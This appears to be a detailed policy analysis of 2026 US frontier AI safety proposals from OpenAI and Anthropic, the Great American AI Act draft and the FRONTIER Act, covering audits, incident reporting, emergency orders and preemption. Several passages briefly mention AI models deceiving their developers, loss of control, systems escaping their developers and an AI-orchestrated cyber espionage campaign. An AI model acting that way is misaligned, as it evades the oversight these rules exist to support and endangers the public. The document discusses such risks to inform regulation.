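On 15 July, Lehane (2026) said in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* that states should share three elements: published safety frameworks with risk assessments, incident reporting and independent audits. He warned that adding much more would cause "policy creep" and a patchwork of laws. He also said states should avoid the "mission creep" of managing national security risks or carrying out highly technical reviews that federal experts could do better. He called the House draft by Obernolte and Trahan "a productive step forward".

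Five weeks later, after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI asked California to add to SB 53 by requiring companies to monitor models during training and evaluation and to strengthen cybersecurity throughout development, Quiroz-Gutierrez reported. These additions would address part of the gap left by the blueprint's focus on deployed models. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, said such rules might be necessary but could also create a "moat" around established firms if they eventually applied to smaller competitors. OpenAI had made a similar point a year earlier, when it told Newsom that large firms could absorb compliance costs but "early-stage teams often cannot".

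In September, Lehane's *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026) called for mandatory national rules for the "handful" of labs with the most capable models. It said OpenAI would support further state laws until Congress acted. OpenAI had already backed audits in a Massachusetts bill and now endorsed four California bills: SB 813 on independent assessors, AB 1405 on auditors, AB 1864 on gene synthesis and SB 1119 on children's use of companion chatbots. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* reported that Newsom had signed two of the four.

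Lehane wrote that OpenAI had declined to endorse some of these bills but reconsidered because of the recent jump in AI capabilities. That may well explain the September endorsements, which followed the Hugging Face incident and new evidence of AI speeding up research. It explains the turn toward state laws less fully, since by May Lehane was already presenting them as a way around the deadlock in Congress.

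Neither the July nor the September statement mentions preemption. In July, Lehane listed among the blueprint's essentials that federal and state efforts should "reinforce one another". But he also wanted "a single national frontier safety regime", and in September he again presented the blueprint as the path to a federal law.

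## Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework of June 2026

On 10 June 2026, eight days after the date on OpenAI's blueprint, Anthropic published a far more demanding proposal than the one it had released in July 2025. In the earlier proposal, it had argued that any regulation "must remain lightweight and flexible", according to PPC Land's *Anthropic proposes new transparency framework for frontier AI models*. Anthropic now wrote that "transparency alone is no longer sufficient" and that the government should have legal authority to block or deter dangerous models. The 19-page *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026) contains the details and is written mainly for the US federal government. In an accompanying essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei gave his own reasons and said the company intended to spend substantial money supporting the proposal.

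### Why Anthropic wanted more than transparency

Amodei's explanation is mostly about timing. In 2023 and 2024, he wrote, Anthropic could see that AI might one day help people make biological weapons or behave dangerously on its own, but not what form the risks would take or how to test for them. A detailed law might have created pointless work and missed the real dangers. He said this had happened with Anthropic's own safety policy, where requirements that hardly mattered could take up 95% of the effort. Transparency laws were meant to produce the evidence for more precise rules later.

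By June 2026 he thought this evidence existed, and most of it came from cybersecurity. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of high-severity vulnerabilities, flaws an attacker could exploit, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic's *Policy* page adds that in late 2025 the company disrupted the first reported cyber espionage campaign orchestrated by AI.

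This is a strong case for binding rules on cyber risk but a weaker one for rules on the framework's other risks, because Amodei wrote only that biological risks "may soon follow" and that serious autonomy risks might not be far behind. Regulating those risks now is in tension with his view that laws should wait until it is clear what form a risk will take. He would presumably answer that Congress is slow, since he worried that even the latest government actions were at least a year behind the technology.

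| | July 2025 proposal | June 2026 framework |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Largest developers; example figures of about $100 million in revenue, or $1 billion in R&D or capital spending | More than 10²⁵ training operations, plus more than $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI R&D |
| Risks | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; models acting against the intentions of developers and users | Biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, automated R&D |
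| Publication | Safety framework and system cards | The same, plus a risk report every six months |
| Outside checks | None | At least one independent evaluator, who publishes a review |
| Enforcement | Civil penalties, with 30 days to correct a violation | Penalties scaled to global revenue; options for blocking or restricting models |
| Preemption | No clause | Only if federal law is at least as strong as the framework, and only for the functions it covers |

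### Which developers and risks it covers

The duties apply to a company only if it develops models that take more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train. It must also either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Unlike the 2025 outline, the framework clearly covers a lab that spends heavily on research but has nothing to sell yet.

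The framework's computing threshold is a tenth of the one in the three state laws, but its financial test exempts small companies. In *AI #173*, Zvi Mowshowitz treated the financial test as the threshold that matters and the computing threshold as a check that the company trains models at all. He worried that people would see the lower computing threshold and panic without noticing the financial test, and suggested either raising the computing threshold to 10²⁶ or dropping it.

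A government agency, which Anthropic does not name, would review the criteria at least once a year. Anthropic acknowledges that dangerous models may become cheaper to train and that a threshold based on capabilities may then make more sense. Until the agency or Congress changed the rule, a small company that trained a dangerous model on a modest budget would have no duties under the framework.

Developers would have to test for four risks: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research and development that could make the other three worse. The last includes AI systems building better AI. The list adds offensive cyber operations, which the 2025 definition largely left out, but omits chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic recommends defining catastrophic risk broadly, as SB 53 does, so developers could still have to report a disaster involving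 a chemical weapon, but they would not have to test for that risk beforehand. Mowshowitz thought these were a good four if one had to choose four, but wanted a general category for unforeseen dangers.

### Risk reports and independent evaluators

As in 2025, developers would have to write, publish and follow a safety framework. They would also have to certify their compliance to the agency every year. The main new document is the risk report, due at least every six months. It would cover every model the company offers to outsiders and any substantially riskier model it uses internally. Each report would have to explain which threats the company is tracking, what its models can do, and how much risk remains after the safeguards. Anthropic also added a test that someone who reads only the public version should reach a similar conclusion about the level of risk as someone with all the company's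 information, so heavy redaction would make the test hard to pass.

The framework is more specific than the 2025 text about when a company must publish a system card. A company would have to publish one when it makes a model generally available that either is materially more capable than its earlier models in one of the four risk areas or has materially weaker safeguards than a comparable model. A release to selected partners would not trigger this requirement. In June 2026 the administration asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 models to vetted partners, according to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Under Anthropic's rule, the public might have had to wait up to six months, until the next risk report, to learn about such a release.

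The framework would require developers to report incidents to the agency within 15 days, as California does, but the 15 days could start as soon as the developer had good reason to believe that an incident had occurred. Neither of Anthropic's 2025 requests to Congress included incident reporting. Developers would have to report the theft of a model's weights even if it had not led to any death or injury, which goes further than the state laws.

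The bigger change is that developers would have to begin regularly engaging at least one independent evaluator within six months of the law's enactment. The evaluator would see the developer's unredacted risk report and system cards, get access to its most capable models, and be able to question the developer. It would then state in a published review whether the analysis was rigorous, whether the redactions were justified, and whether it disagreed with the developer about the level of risk. It could criticise the developer freely as long as it did not disclose confidential information.

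Evaluators under Anthropic's framework would judge the risk itself as well as compliance, whereas Illinois's auditors judge only compliance. This helps with the main weakness of the 2025 proposal. If a lab relied on a useless biology test, an evaluator could say publicly that the test was useless and that the lab had understated the danger.

The evaluator's independence is less secure. Developers would choose their own evaluators, at least at first, and Anthropic acknowledged that some might go "evaluator shopping" for the most generous one. It suggested that the government rate evaluators and randomly assign the best ones in high-stakes cases, and that public or pooled industry money pay for the work. But these are ideas for building up the profession, and the basic duty is less clear. It bars evaluators from having a financial interest in the developer but leaves unclear whether they may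 take a fee from it.

As in 2025, the proposal resembled the company's voluntary policy. The 24 February version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) already provided for risk reports and external review.

### Security, penalties and whistleblowers

Developers would have to protect their model weights, training systems and internal processes against both outsiders and their own staff. They would hire or assign people to attack those defenses, then tell the agency what kinds of weaknesses they found and whether they had fixed them. The public would get only a general description. The framework also calls for channels to report distillation attacks, in which someone uses a model's answers to train another model to copy its abilities. Evaluators with access to models without their usual safeguards would also need strong security, since thieves could otherwise target them.

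Civil penalties would rise with repeated violations and with the company's global annual revenue, but Anthropic did not suggest a percentage. For scale, 1% of Anthropic's annualized revenue in October 2025 would have been $70 million, far above the maximum penalties in the state laws. The framework no longer includes the 30-day period for correcting violations.

The list of offences includes failing to run required evaluations, publish a safety framework or report incidents, but oddly omits failing to follow the framework. A company that ignored its own safeguards might escape a penalty under that clause if it admitted doing so, although lying about it would be illegal.

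The whistleblower section is stronger than in 2025. It covers contractors as well as employees, bans retaliation against people who report in good faith, and bars contracts that would stop them from reporting. Companies would need an anonymous internal channel for reporting serious public safety risks as well as compliance problems, so an engineer could report a careless test they considered dangerous even if it was legal.

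### The power to block a model

In his essay, Amodei compared frontier models to aircraft and wanted regulation modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The Institute for Security and Technology called Anthropic's plan an "FAA-style testing regime". The comparison fits the essay better than the framework. The FAA must certify a new type of airliner before it enters service, but Anthropic's framework does not require an evaluator or an official to approve a model before release. The evaluator reviews the developer's most recent risk report, which may predate the model. OpenAI's blueprint is stricter on this point because it would eventually require a government evaluation before release, but it gives the government no power to act on a bad result.

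Anthropic would give the government that power, but offers several versions of it. The agency could act if a company had not completed the required reports or evaluations, if its evaluator was unqualified or not disinterested enough, or if the evaluator had too little time or access. It could also act if the developer's own assessment or the independent one found a significant risk of catastrophe even with the safeguards.

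An evaluator might report that a model already on sale gives useful help with a dangerous pathogen and that its safeguards are easy to get around. Under a light version of the scheme, the agency could only sue for a fine. The model would stay available in the meantime, and the agency would have to rely on the prospect of a large penalty to get the company to fix it.

With heavier powers, the agency could itself bar the company from releasing more models until it fixed the problem. In extreme cases, the agency could restrict access to the model already on sale, and the company could challenge the order through a fast-track court review. For imminent catastrophic risks, Anthropic also describes a compromise in which a temporary restriction takes effect at once but lapses after a set period unless a court upholds it. Lawmakers could mix these options, and Anthropic said they could start with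 a lighter approach and strengthen it later.

The safeguards against political misuse are fairly strict. Under one option, the agency could act only on the listed violations, not on its own view of how dangerous a model was. It would have to treat equally capable models alike and could not favor or punish a developer for unrelated reasons. These limits would make it harder for an administration to use safety rules against a company it disliked. They would also prevent the agency from acting if government scientists found a serious danger that a competent evaluator had missed. A government agency could avoid this problem by doing the evaluations itself, which Anthropic allows for.

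The framework's risk reports and security duties cover models that companies use only internally, so Mowshowitz overstated the gap when he criticised it for ignoring them. But it is unclear whether the agency could stop companies from using such models. The framework sometimes uses "deploy" to include internal use, so a statute with the same wording might give the agency that power, though a developer would have good reason to dispute this.

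The second half of the framework recommends government spending and rules to make attacks less damaging, whichever model an attacker uses. The recommendations include screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling respirators for essential workers, and funding cybersecurity agencies to handle 10 to 100 times as many reported software flaws. For loss of control and automated research, Anthropic offers only promising directions, such as ways to detect and shut down systems that have escaped their developers. Mowshowitz called this "very disappointing" because he considers those the biggest risks.

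### Who would judge "at least as strong"?

Anthropic now opposed any preemption of state law unless Congress enacted a federal law "at least as strong as the framework we are proposing today". Reuters' *Anthropic urges US to require safety tests for most capable AI models* (2026) led with this demand. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* called the demand a "direct shot" at the White House's campaign against state AI laws.

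The condition ruled out two bargains under discussion in Washington that month. The first was the House discussion draft, which Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described on 4 June. The second was a trade with the White House. Transformer's *A Fable about the future of power* noted reports that the White House was offering support for child protection measures in exchange for preemption, but even a strict child safety law would not meet a condition about catastrophic risk.

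Congress would decide whether its own law was strong enough. Anthropic's condition has no legal force, so a court would apply a broad preemption clause even if the federal law were too weak to meet that condition. Congress could write a check into the statute, for instance by delaying preemption until an agency certified that the federal tests were working, but Anthropic did not propose any such mechanism. The state laws' deference provisions do name a state office to decide whether a federal rule is good enough.

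In practice, the condition mainly guides which bills Anthropic itself supports, and its wording leaves the company a lot of discretion. The full text requires a federal regime that "meets or exceeds the strongest measures" in the framework, which seems to include the power to restrict models already in use. Under the summary, the law must be as strong as the framework, which allows a lighter start. A law that only let an agency sue for fines would probably fail the full text's test but could arguably pass the summary's. In October an Anthropic spokesperson said the company's leaked draft bill "represents the proposals" in the framework, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Hashim (2026), however, in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called the bill much weaker than Obernolte and Trahan's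 FRONTIER Act.

The benchmark is also Anthropic's framework, not the strictest state law, so a federal law with Anthropic's 15-day deadline and no emergency warning would satisfy the condition on incident reporting. If Congress chose to take over incident reporting, it could displace the 72-hour deadlines in New York and Illinois and the 24-hour emergency warnings in all three states, leaving the public with less protection.

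The limits on preemption are much clearer. Federal law would displace state rules only on functions that Congress had expressly taken over, such as testing for catastrophic risk, licensing evaluators and closely related reporting. Courts would resolve doubtful cases in the states' favor. People could still sue under state law, and a company could not defend itself merely by showing that it had followed the federal rules.

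This is considerably narrower than OpenAI's request to preempt state laws on "the same frontier safety risks". If Congress required testing and incident reports but set no rules on protecting model weights, a state could still require that protection under Anthropic's approach. It probably could not under OpenAI's wording, because theft of the weights poses the same risks. Anthropic does, however, appear to accept federal rules as the maximum for any function that Congress takes over.

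### Reactions

Groups worried about human extinction from AI mostly thought Anthropic had asked for too little. Alex Amadori of the campaign group ControlAI argued that governments must restrict the development of powerful AI worldwide, because controls on deployment would come too late. *Alex Amadori's Shortform* also quoted Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who accused Amodei of "softpedaling" with a single throwaway line on loss of control. A commenter replied that Amodei had called for testing, audits and the power to block releases, and asked what Amodei had left out apart from models used internally. Amadori answered that leaving out those models was one important omission.

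The commenter was right that loss of control is one of the four risks developers would have to test for. But that does not answer Amadori's objection, because the framework lets companies keep building more powerful systems. Amodei argues in the essay that AI may soon need tougher measures, like those for nuclear materials, but that governments should regulate the dangers now emerging and prepare to move faster later.

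Opponents of regulation attacked Anthropic's motives. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted accusations that the company wanted strict rules to lock in its dominance, or was using frightening scenarios as marketing. Mowshowitz reported that David Sacks endorsed the writer Cal Newport's argument that AI companies would stop building the technology if they truly believed their own warnings. Dean Ball thought it would be irresponsible to ask the companies to keep quiet. But he criticised Anthropic for hiring most of the main architects of President Biden's AI policy early in Trump's term, which he considered needlessly provocative if the company really expected powerful AI soon.

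On 12 June, two days after the framework appeared, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026). The export controls led Anthropic to end all public access to both models. In *28 June 2026*, Evans (2026) found it funny that people who had spent years asking for restrictions then objected to them, although he also called the government's process a mess.

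Anthropic's framework offers a fair answer to the charge of hypocrisy. The company had asked for action based on defined violations, equal treatment of developers and quick access to a court, whereas Mowshowitz wrote that the government had shut down Fable on 90 minutes' notice. But he also saw a problem for Anthropic's plan. The framework would let the agency impose temporary restrictions in response to an imminent risk, and officials had treated Fable as an imminent risk when, in his view, none existed. The proposed court review might reverse such an order, but only after the model had gone offline.

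Tech Policy Press reported that a bipartisan group in Congress demanded to know the legal basis for the export controls. That concern could help Anthropic's case for a statute with clear limits, but it was not support for the framework. Axios described the framework as going far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington. After Amodei published another appeal for federal regulation around the start of December, Terry (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, published in the conservative *National Review*, that Amodei's proposals had met with "a chilly reception outside Anthropic".

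## The Great American AI Act draft and the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft on 4 June 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum counted it among the first bipartisan attempts in Congress to address both frontier AI safety and preemption. According to Bullock, Obernolte had supported the ten-year moratorium of 2025 and then spent months trying to get a Democrat to join him on a preemption bill. Trahan wrote that she came to support one because of the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model.

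### The June draft

Most of the draft's 269 pages covered other subjects, including AI education, labor statistics and fraud. One section would have made employers disclose when AI was a substantial factor in a mass layoff. The duties on frontier developers were in the first part, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office.

A developer with annual revenue above $500 million would have had to write, publish and follow a safety framework. Developers with revenue between $50 million and $500 million would only have had to publish a transparency report with each new model and report critical safety incidents. According to *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet*, this lighter tier would have mattered little, because nearly every developer was either large enough for the full duties or too small for any. Incident reports would have been due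 to CAISI within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone faced an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

The draft went further than Illinois on audits. It would have required every large developer to hire an independent verification organization, a private body licensed by CAISI. Twice a year, the organization would check whether the company was following its framework and whether the framework reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. Nobody could sue the organization over losses caused by a model it had audited.

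The draft would have established CAISI in statute, authorized $100 million a year for it from 2027 to 2029, and let it pay technical experts above the normal government scale. Its existing budget was $15 million, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026).

Fines could reach $1 million per violation, with each day of a continuing violation counting separately. The Future of Privacy Forum suggested that this might be weaker than the state laws, because New York and Illinois allow $3 million for later violations and don't clearly limit the total for a single day. But with the daily count, a company that left its framework unpublished for 30 days could owe $30 million.

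The whistleblower section would have entitled employees and contractors to reinstatement and double back pay if a company punished them for reporting a violation of federal AI law. The Future of Privacy Forum noted that the section lacked the anonymous internal reporting channel that California and Illinois require.

In return, states would have lost the power for three years to enforce any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model", as quoted in MLex's *US Reps. Obernolte, Trahan unveil framework to preempt state AI development laws* (2026). General laws, common law claims and rules on the use of AI would have survived.

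Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the three state frontier laws, meaning that similar federal duties would replace them. It said the draft would "preempt" California's AB 2013, which makes developers publish summaries of their training data, and part of SB 942, which requires watermarks on AI-generated content. Roll Call pointed out that the draft itself did not distinguish between the two. The effects still differed, because the draft replaced the watermark duty only with voluntary standards.

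Trahan's office said the three-year limit on preemption would force Congress to revisit the subject. Roll Call reported that CAISI's authorities would also end after three years. The verification organizations needed licences from CAISI, so the federal audits could have lapsed just as the states regained the power to require their own.

### Bullock's case for and against the draft

Charlie Bullock, the LawAI researcher who had criticized Ball's draft statute, called this the best federal framework for frontier AI yet proposed. He still concluded that passing it as written would do more harm than good.

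His first argument for the draft was that running an audit and disclosure program would let the government start gaining the experience it lacks. AI might create extremely serious national security risks within ten years, he argued, and possibly within two. In his view, only the federal government has the resources and constitutional role to manage those risks, and it cannot build the necessary expertise in a few months.

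He also thought federal officials could make the same duties more effective than a state could. Illinois tells auditors to follow generally accepted standards but gives no state office explicit power to write them. Since developers choose and pay their auditors, he expected auditors to compete to cause their customers the least trouble. Under the draft, CAISI could set rules on conflicts of interest and take away a bad auditor's licence.

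Bullock wrote that xAI complied with SB 53 by publishing a bare-bones safety framework in general terms, and that California had no realistic way to demand more. The draft would have let the Commerce Department set minimum quality standards for these frameworks.

Bullock found two weaknesses in these provisions. The whistleblower section covered only reports of legal violations, which California already protected, and left out employees who warned the government about a serious but lawful danger. It was also unclear what would happen if a company hired an auditor, handed over its records and then ignored the findings. Trahan's office told him it might fix both. He doubted that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, would make the program a priority, but thought the legal powers were worth having in case the administration changed its mind.

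He objected mainly to the preemption clause. No existing federal preemption law uses the phrase "specifically regulating", so he looked at how courts had read similar clauses. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, California had banned the sale of certain pork on animal welfare grounds, while federal law kept states from regulating slaughterhouses. The Supreme Court struck down the sales ban because it in effect regulated how slaughterhouses operated. By the same logic, a state rule on chatbots would regulate development if companies could realistically obey it only by retraining their models.

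On that reading, the clause would have displaced far more than the three frontier laws. Bullock listed a Texas law that bans developing AI systems intended to produce child sexual abuse material, Colorado's replacement for its algorithmic bias law, and California privacy rules on automated decisions. He was unsure whether the clause would also have displaced Idaho's chatbot safety law and similar laws.

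He cared even more about the laws that states would otherwise pass in 2027, 2028 and 2029. The existing state laws were meant as a foundation, and he expected public support for stronger ones to grow with the risks. States had also found it much easier than Congress to pass AI laws. If Congress blocked new state laws and then failed to act again, the country could be left with rules designed for the models of 2026.

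The three-year limit partly addresses this, since states would regain their powers unless Congress extended the ban. But three years is a long time in AI. Anthropic had announced Mythos only two months before the draft appeared, and Bullock himself described how much it had already changed the debate in Washington.

He proposed a one-to-one exchange in which Congress would replace state rules on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports with strong federal rules on the same subjects. He thought this would win over most of the AI safety community, along with child safety groups that had no reason to give up their state laws for a bill that did little for children. He also warned critics against simply rejecting the draft, because the government's June order against Anthropic's Fable model had shown how officials would act without a statute. They had relied on powers written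 for other purposes and given the company no due process.

### Opposition in June

House Democrats rejected the draft on the day it appeared. Ted Lieu, Valerie Foushee and Josh Gottheimer, who chair the Democratic House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy, wrote in its *House AI Commission Joint Statement on Proposed Discussion Draft on AI* (2026) that the draft "does not meet the enormity of the moment". They added that many of the groups they consulted did not consider it a basis for productive dialogue. Bullock thought the criticism was misguided because most federal bills introduced until then would have required much less of developers.

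Some Republicans objected to any preemption. Chip Roy of Texas called it a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The White House, by contrast, was sceptical of strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

Unions were blunter in AFT's *Union Leaders Urge Congress to Reject the Great American AI Act*, in which the presidents of a teachers' union and a flight attendants' union answered "Hard no" and called the draft a giveaway to the AI industry. Both unions represent workers who might have gained from the draft's section on layoffs, but they evidently did not think it was worth losing state laws.

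On 18 June, more than 100 organizations signed Demand Progress' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026), a letter to congressional leaders. The signatories included Public Citizen, Common Sense Media, the Consumer Federation of America and the Service Employees International Union. They argued that development and deployment cannot be separated, because the only way to stop a model from explaining how to build a bioweapon is to train it not to. "Only" is too strong, since filters can block some answers after training, but the signatories cited the companies' own safety frameworks as evidence that most of this prevention happens in training.

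The letter also warned that, regardless of how courts would eventually rule, a state attorney general with a small budget might decline to enforce a law if an AI company could delay the case for years by arguing that the law regulated development. The signatories wanted a federal minimum that states could build on.

Safety groups also objected to the preemption clause. Brad Carson, the president of ARI, called preemption a "generational mistake", and his group ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose it. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the attention to loss of control but said that a national standard should protect at least as much as it preempts.

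The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against large technology companies, published polls from the sponsors' districts. Gizmodo's *New Bipartisan Legislation Takes a Big Step Forward in Restricting State Regulation* reported that 56% of Obernolte's constituents opposed what the pollsters called his "efforts to weaken California's AI laws governing catastrophic risk", and that 63% of Trahan's took a similar view. The wording encouraged opposition by presenting the bill as weakening the laws and leaving out the federal duties.

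Industry was friendlier to the draft. Linda Moore of TechNet, a trade group for technology executives, said it should advance a long-overdue conversation about national rules. NetChoice, another trade group, supported the effort in general but objected to an "aggressive auditing regime" that could expose trade secrets. OpenAI's Chris Lehane also welcomed the draft in July. Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026) reported that, six days after the draft's release, Anthropic asked Congress not to block state laws without a "rigorous" federal one. The draft fell short of the framework Anthropic published the same day it made that request.

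Trahan said she was open to changes. She told reporters she would not have started "if I didn't believe that something needs to happen this year" (Bloomberg Government, *Bipartisan AI Framework Open to Changes, Key House Democrat Says*, 2026). After the government's order against Anthropic, she argued that appointees were deciding company by company who could use the newest models, with "No law. No process. No oversight" (quoted by Tech Policy Press).

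### The FRONTIER Act's tiers of developer

On 23 July, Obernolte, Trahan and the four colleagues who had released the draft with them introduced the FRONTIER Act. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records its number, H.R. 9925, and its referral to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee. The 74-page bill kept only the draft's provisions on frontier models.

The text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), places some duties on every company that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Such a company must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified model and must report critical safety incidents. Two higher tiers add further duties:

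| | Large frontier developer | Very large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue over 36 months | More than $50 million | More than $5 billion |
| AI development spending over 36 months | At least $1 billion | At least $10 billion |
| Added duties | Safety framework, annual compliance audit, registration, regular reports on risks from internal use | All of these, plus ongoing assessment by a licensed verification organization |

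The framework duty would apply only to a company that meets both financial tests, counting its affiliates. A lab that spends heavily but has nothing to sell, such as Safe Superintelligence, could therefore avoid it. The new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would administer the law, could raise the thresholds but not lower them. If dangerous models became cheaper to train, Congress would have to pass another law to cover the companies that made them.

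### Frameworks, reports and audits

Large developers would have to write, publish and follow a safety framework within a year of the law's enactment. The framework would have to cover mostly the same topics as the one California requires, but the under secretary would set minimum requirements and review them every year. This could prevent a company from satisfying the law with a useless biology test, if the under secretary wrote demanding rules.

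Companies could redact their public documents but would have to send the under secretary the unredacted versions. If they released a model confidentially for security reasons, they could delay publishing its transparency report, as long as the government received the report by the time of the release. The ban on false statements is fairly narrow and would apply to knowing falsehoods in transparency reports. A separate rule would penalize very large developers for misrepresentations in their responses to assessments.

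Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it has occurred. A theft of model weights or a loss of control counts even if nobody is hurt, and *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that three of the four kinds of incident require no harm. The bill also restored the reporting of incidents in which a model deceives its developer and the disclosure of who owns the company, both of which the Future of Privacy Forum had found missing from the draft.

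A large developer would have to hire an outside auditor each year to check whether it had followed its framework. The auditor would need relevant expertise but no licence, and would have to meet the same financial independence tests as in Illinois.

Licensed verification organizations would have a harder job of judging whether a very large developer's safeguards are good enough. The test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is an unusual safety standard, because a model with enormous commercial or medical value could pass despite a considerable risk of disaster. The verifier would have to estimate both the benefits and the risk, and nobody yet has a reliable method for either.

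At least every six months, the verifier would send its assessment report to the company and the under secretary at the same time. The company would have 14 days to explain what it will do about any weaknesses, and the verifier would then have seven days to say whether that is adequate. By day 30, the company would have to send its response and the verifier's opinion to the under secretary and publish a redacted copy of the original report. The assessments would also cover models that the company uses only internally.

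A verifier could lose its licence if a model it approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient fix. This would give verifiers a reason to be strict with the companies paying them. But the bill also shields verifiers from almost all lawsuits. A victim would have to prove willful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence.

The bill does not directly require a company to carry out the verifier's recommendations. The under secretary must write rules on when corrective action becomes mandatory, and a court might have to decide how far those rules can go.

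### Emergency orders

The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. This power would cover development and internal use as well as release, and an order would normally extend to modified versions of the model. Breaking an order could cost $10 million per violation per day, and anyone who did so willfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

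The secretary would normally have to give the company notice and a chance to fix the problem, but could act without notice if the danger was too urgent. A provisional order would last at most 45 days. If the company requested a hearing, the secretary would have to show there that adequate evidence supported the order, and decide within 30 days of the request. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed on a new finding.

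The company could not ask a court to review the provisional order until the final one was issued, unless it claimed the law itself was unconstitutional. A model could therefore be offline for about six weeks before a judge examined the evidence. Anthropic's framework had offered Congress an option with faster court review. The framework's list of violations would also have allowed the agency to act on significant risks that were not yet imminent.

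These orders would be the only way for the federal government to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This limit might have prevented the June order against Anthropic, which relied on export controls. But officials could try to avoid it by giving a different reason, such as foreign espionage.

### The narrower preemption clause

The bill bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits and verification of how developers handle those risks, and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan says the clause is aimed at laws such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. But as in Ball's draft, the word "new" makes it unclear whether existing state laws would remain in force.

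States would keep their general laws, their rules on how people and companies use AI, their laws protecting minors, and control over their own use of AI. Whistleblower protections in California and Illinois would also remain in force, because they fall outside the three areas. A state could probably still require a specific safeguard, such as a way to shut a model down, although a developer might argue that the rule conflicted with the federal law.

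The heading of the incident-reporting clause refers to frontier AI, but the clause covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", not only those involving frontier models or catastrophic risks. If a state required developers to report cases where a chatbot gave adults dangerous medical advice, a company could claim that federal law preempted the requirement, even though no federal duty would replace it.

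The bill also creates a timing problem because it does not delay preemption until the federal system is ready. Frameworks would be due after a year, and very large developers would have a further year after the first suitable verifier received its licence. The government would have 180 days to set up a way to receive incident reports. If existing state laws lost their force at enactment, a company whose model weights were stolen in the third month might have no state or federal office to report the theft to, unless lives were at immediate risk.

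### What changed, and what came from the companies

| Provision | Company proposals | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full duties apply to | Anthropic: more than $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research a year; OpenAI: no figures | Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue | Developers above $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over 36 months |
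| Safety framework and model reports | Both companies | Taken over, with federal quality standards | Kept, with federal minimum requirements |
| Incident reports | Anthropic: 15 days; OpenAI: deployed models only, no deadline | 15 days | Strengthened to 72 hours |
| Outside checks | OpenAI: yearly compliance audit; Anthropic: published review of risk | Strengthened: licensed verifiers check both, twice a year | Compliance audit every year; licensed risk assessment only for very large developers |
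| Federal tests before release | OpenAI, without a veto | Dropped; voluntary testing only | Dropped |
| Power to stop a model | Anthropic, with several options | None | Added for imminent catastrophic risk |
| Security of model weights | Both companies: a direct duty | Weakened: the framework must cover it | Same as draft |
| Whistleblowers | Both companies | Weakened: only for reporting violations of federal AI law | Dropped |
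| Federal office | OpenAI: a stronger CAISI; Anthropic: unnamed agency | CAISI, with $100 million a year | New under secretary; no CAISI funding |
| Public register of developers | Neither company | None | Added, with ownership details filed with the government |
| Maximum penalties | Anthropic: scaled to global revenue; OpenAI: no figures | $1 million per violation per day | Same, with $10 million for breaking an emergency order |
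| Preemption | OpenAI: laws on the same frontier safety risks; Anthropic: only functions that federal law takes over | Laws specifically regulating AI development, for three years | Three subjects, with no end date |

Both texts would let state attorneys general ask to receive the reports and help enforce the federal duties, which neither company had proposed. This would restore some of the states' role, although under the July bill a federal lawsuit would pause a state's case over the same violations.

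The similarities in the table are weak evidence that the companies influenced the sponsors. Anthropic published its June framework after the draft, and OpenAI published its blueprint only two days before the draft, which followed months of negotiation. OpenAI's Sam Altman met congressional leaders that week, according to the Institute for Security and Technology, but that does not show that he changed the text.

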